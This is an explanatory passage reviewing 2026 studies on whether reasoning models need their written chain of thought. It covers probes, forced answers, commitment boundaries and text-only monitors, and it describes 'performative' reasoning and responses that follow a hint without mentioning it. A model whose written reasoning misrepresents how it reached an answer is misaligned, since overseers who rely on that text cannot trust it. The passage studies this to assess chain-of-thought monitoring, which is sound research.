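Another result from Han and colleagues suggests that a model doesn't necessarily need its written reasoning when no answer is readable beforehand. They used ordering puzzles of the kind that Gemma seemed to solve only while writing. During the written reasoning, their probe found the final answer just before a wrong name no more often than chance. Yet when Qwen3.5-4B had to answer such puzzles directly, it got 58% right, against 17% by chance, so it could solve many of them in its layers.

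The probe may have missed the answer, or the model may not compute it until it has to give one. *Why2Speak* (2026), which studied models that decide whether to intervene, offers some support for the second explanation. When the model reasoned in writing first, its decision was hard to read until the end of the text. In a mode without written reasoning, the decision was almost perfectly readable by the end of the prompt. This suggests that a model may postpone work it could do at once when it is going to write out its reasoning.

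### Commitment points in the text

Researchers can avoid probes altogether by cutting the reasoning short and making the model answer. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, did this after every sentence. If *p*i is the model's confidence in its top answer after sentence *i*, the commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest rise:

*i*\* = the *i* for which *p*i − *p*i−1 is largest

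If confidence is 30% with no reasoning, then 35%, 90% and 92% after the first three sentences (invented figures), the boundary is the second sentence, where confidence rises most. In gpt-oss-20B, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the next largest, so the answer usually settled in one jump. The boundary came after 43% to 68% of the reasoning in gpt-oss-20B, depending on the task, but after only 13% to 23% in Gemma 4 26B A4B. Scalena and colleagues excluded questions that the models answered correctly without reasoning, so even where the reasoning helped, much of it came after the answer had settled.

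Scalena and colleagues tested the boundary by changing numbers in gpt-oss-20B's solutions to competition mathematics problems. Changing 20% of the numbers before the boundary left 61% of answers intact, while changing 20% after it left 95% intact. The second test was easier, because it kept the sound reasoning before the boundary, whereas the first removed everything after the boundary and gave the model no chance to recover. Even so, changing half of the later numbers altered 28% of answers. The claim that the later steps have little or no influence therefore seems too strong, since errors in those steps can change the model's answer even though it may not need them.

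A forced answer also isn't always the answer the model would eventually give. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, distinguish the chance that an answer given now is right from the chance that the eventual answer will be right. They took 90 points at which a small reasoning model already had the correct answer and inserted a one-sentence claim that a wrong answer was correct. The model was then right only 32% of the time when forced to answer immediately, but 94% of the time when allowed to continue, which is about as often as without the misleading claim.

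Conversely, a probe trained to predict the final answer may succeed before the model could give that answer if stopped, because the question makes the outcome predictable. Forced answers and probes for the final answer therefore measure different things, and their results can differ without either being wrong.

Once the model had a correct answer, more reasoning rarely changed it. Zhou and colleagues continued the reasoning four times from each of 379 such points, and for 348 of those points, all four continuations ended with the correct answer.

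### Easy and hard problems

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest comparison by question difficulty. It tracked two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, using probes, forced answers and a monitor that read only the text. On MMLU, the probes and forced answers predicted the final choice well from the start, long before the monitor could. In 215 of DeepSeek-R1's 522 responses, the probe's confidence stayed at or above 90% throughout. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually together.

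Boppana and colleagues call the reasoning on easy questions performative, meaning that the model keeps reasoning in writing after it has become confident. The description fits a response in which the model says it needs to recall a term when the probe already shows the answer. But the monitor had to wait until the text indicated a conclusion, so a person who strongly suspects B and checks the other options before saying so would produce the same gap. Changes of mind in the text were about half as common when the probe's confidence was high throughout, so at least some of the expressed doubt was probably real.

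Parity, the task of saying whether a digit appears an even or odd number of times in a list, is the other extreme. Models that have to answer directly do little better than guessing. Xu and colleagues found that the final answer stayed at about 50% in their lens until the model had counted the last digit in writing, then rose to 94% or more. The question contained the whole list, so a model that had counted silently could have had the answer earlier. Together, the poor direct accuracy and the late readable answer are strong evidence that the model needed to count in writing.

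Arithmetic word problems also seem to need written reasoning. In Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Llama 3.1 8B solved 84.6% of them with written reasoning and 8.7% without. Copying a single vector from the reasoning into a direct-answer run produced the right answer for 99.5% of problems, but this figure counts a problem as solved if any copy worked, and a 100-token solution allows about 1,600 different copies. Many of the successful copies made the model write out its reasoning again, so they don't show that the copied vector already contained the answer.

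Difficulty depends on the model as well as the question. Among the DeepSeek-R1 models that Boppana and colleagues tested on MMLU, the probe could read the final answer better at the start of the reasoning in larger models. In the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy started near chance and rose sharply only in the second half of the reasoning. A later model may therefore be able to answer directly a question that an earlier model had to reason through in writing, as GPT-6 Astra did with chains of ten lookups.

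A hint can also make a hard question easy. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) measured how much each written step changed the likely outcome. Without a hint, most responses contained at least one step that made a lasting difference. When the prompt suggested an answer, the model agreed with it 95% of the time, up from 37%, and most responses contained no such step. A monitor could read a full argument in both cases.

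A model's written reasoning can describe how it reached its answer even when the model doesn't need that text to answer. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) examined responses that followed a hint without mentioning it. They trained the models to forget individual steps of their written reasoning, then asked for the answer directly. For Llama 3.2 3B, this changed the answer in at least half of the cases they could test, so the direct answer apparently relied on some of the same knowledge as the text. Replacing the reasoning with three dots, which tests whether the model needs the text at all, often led to a different conclusion about the same model.
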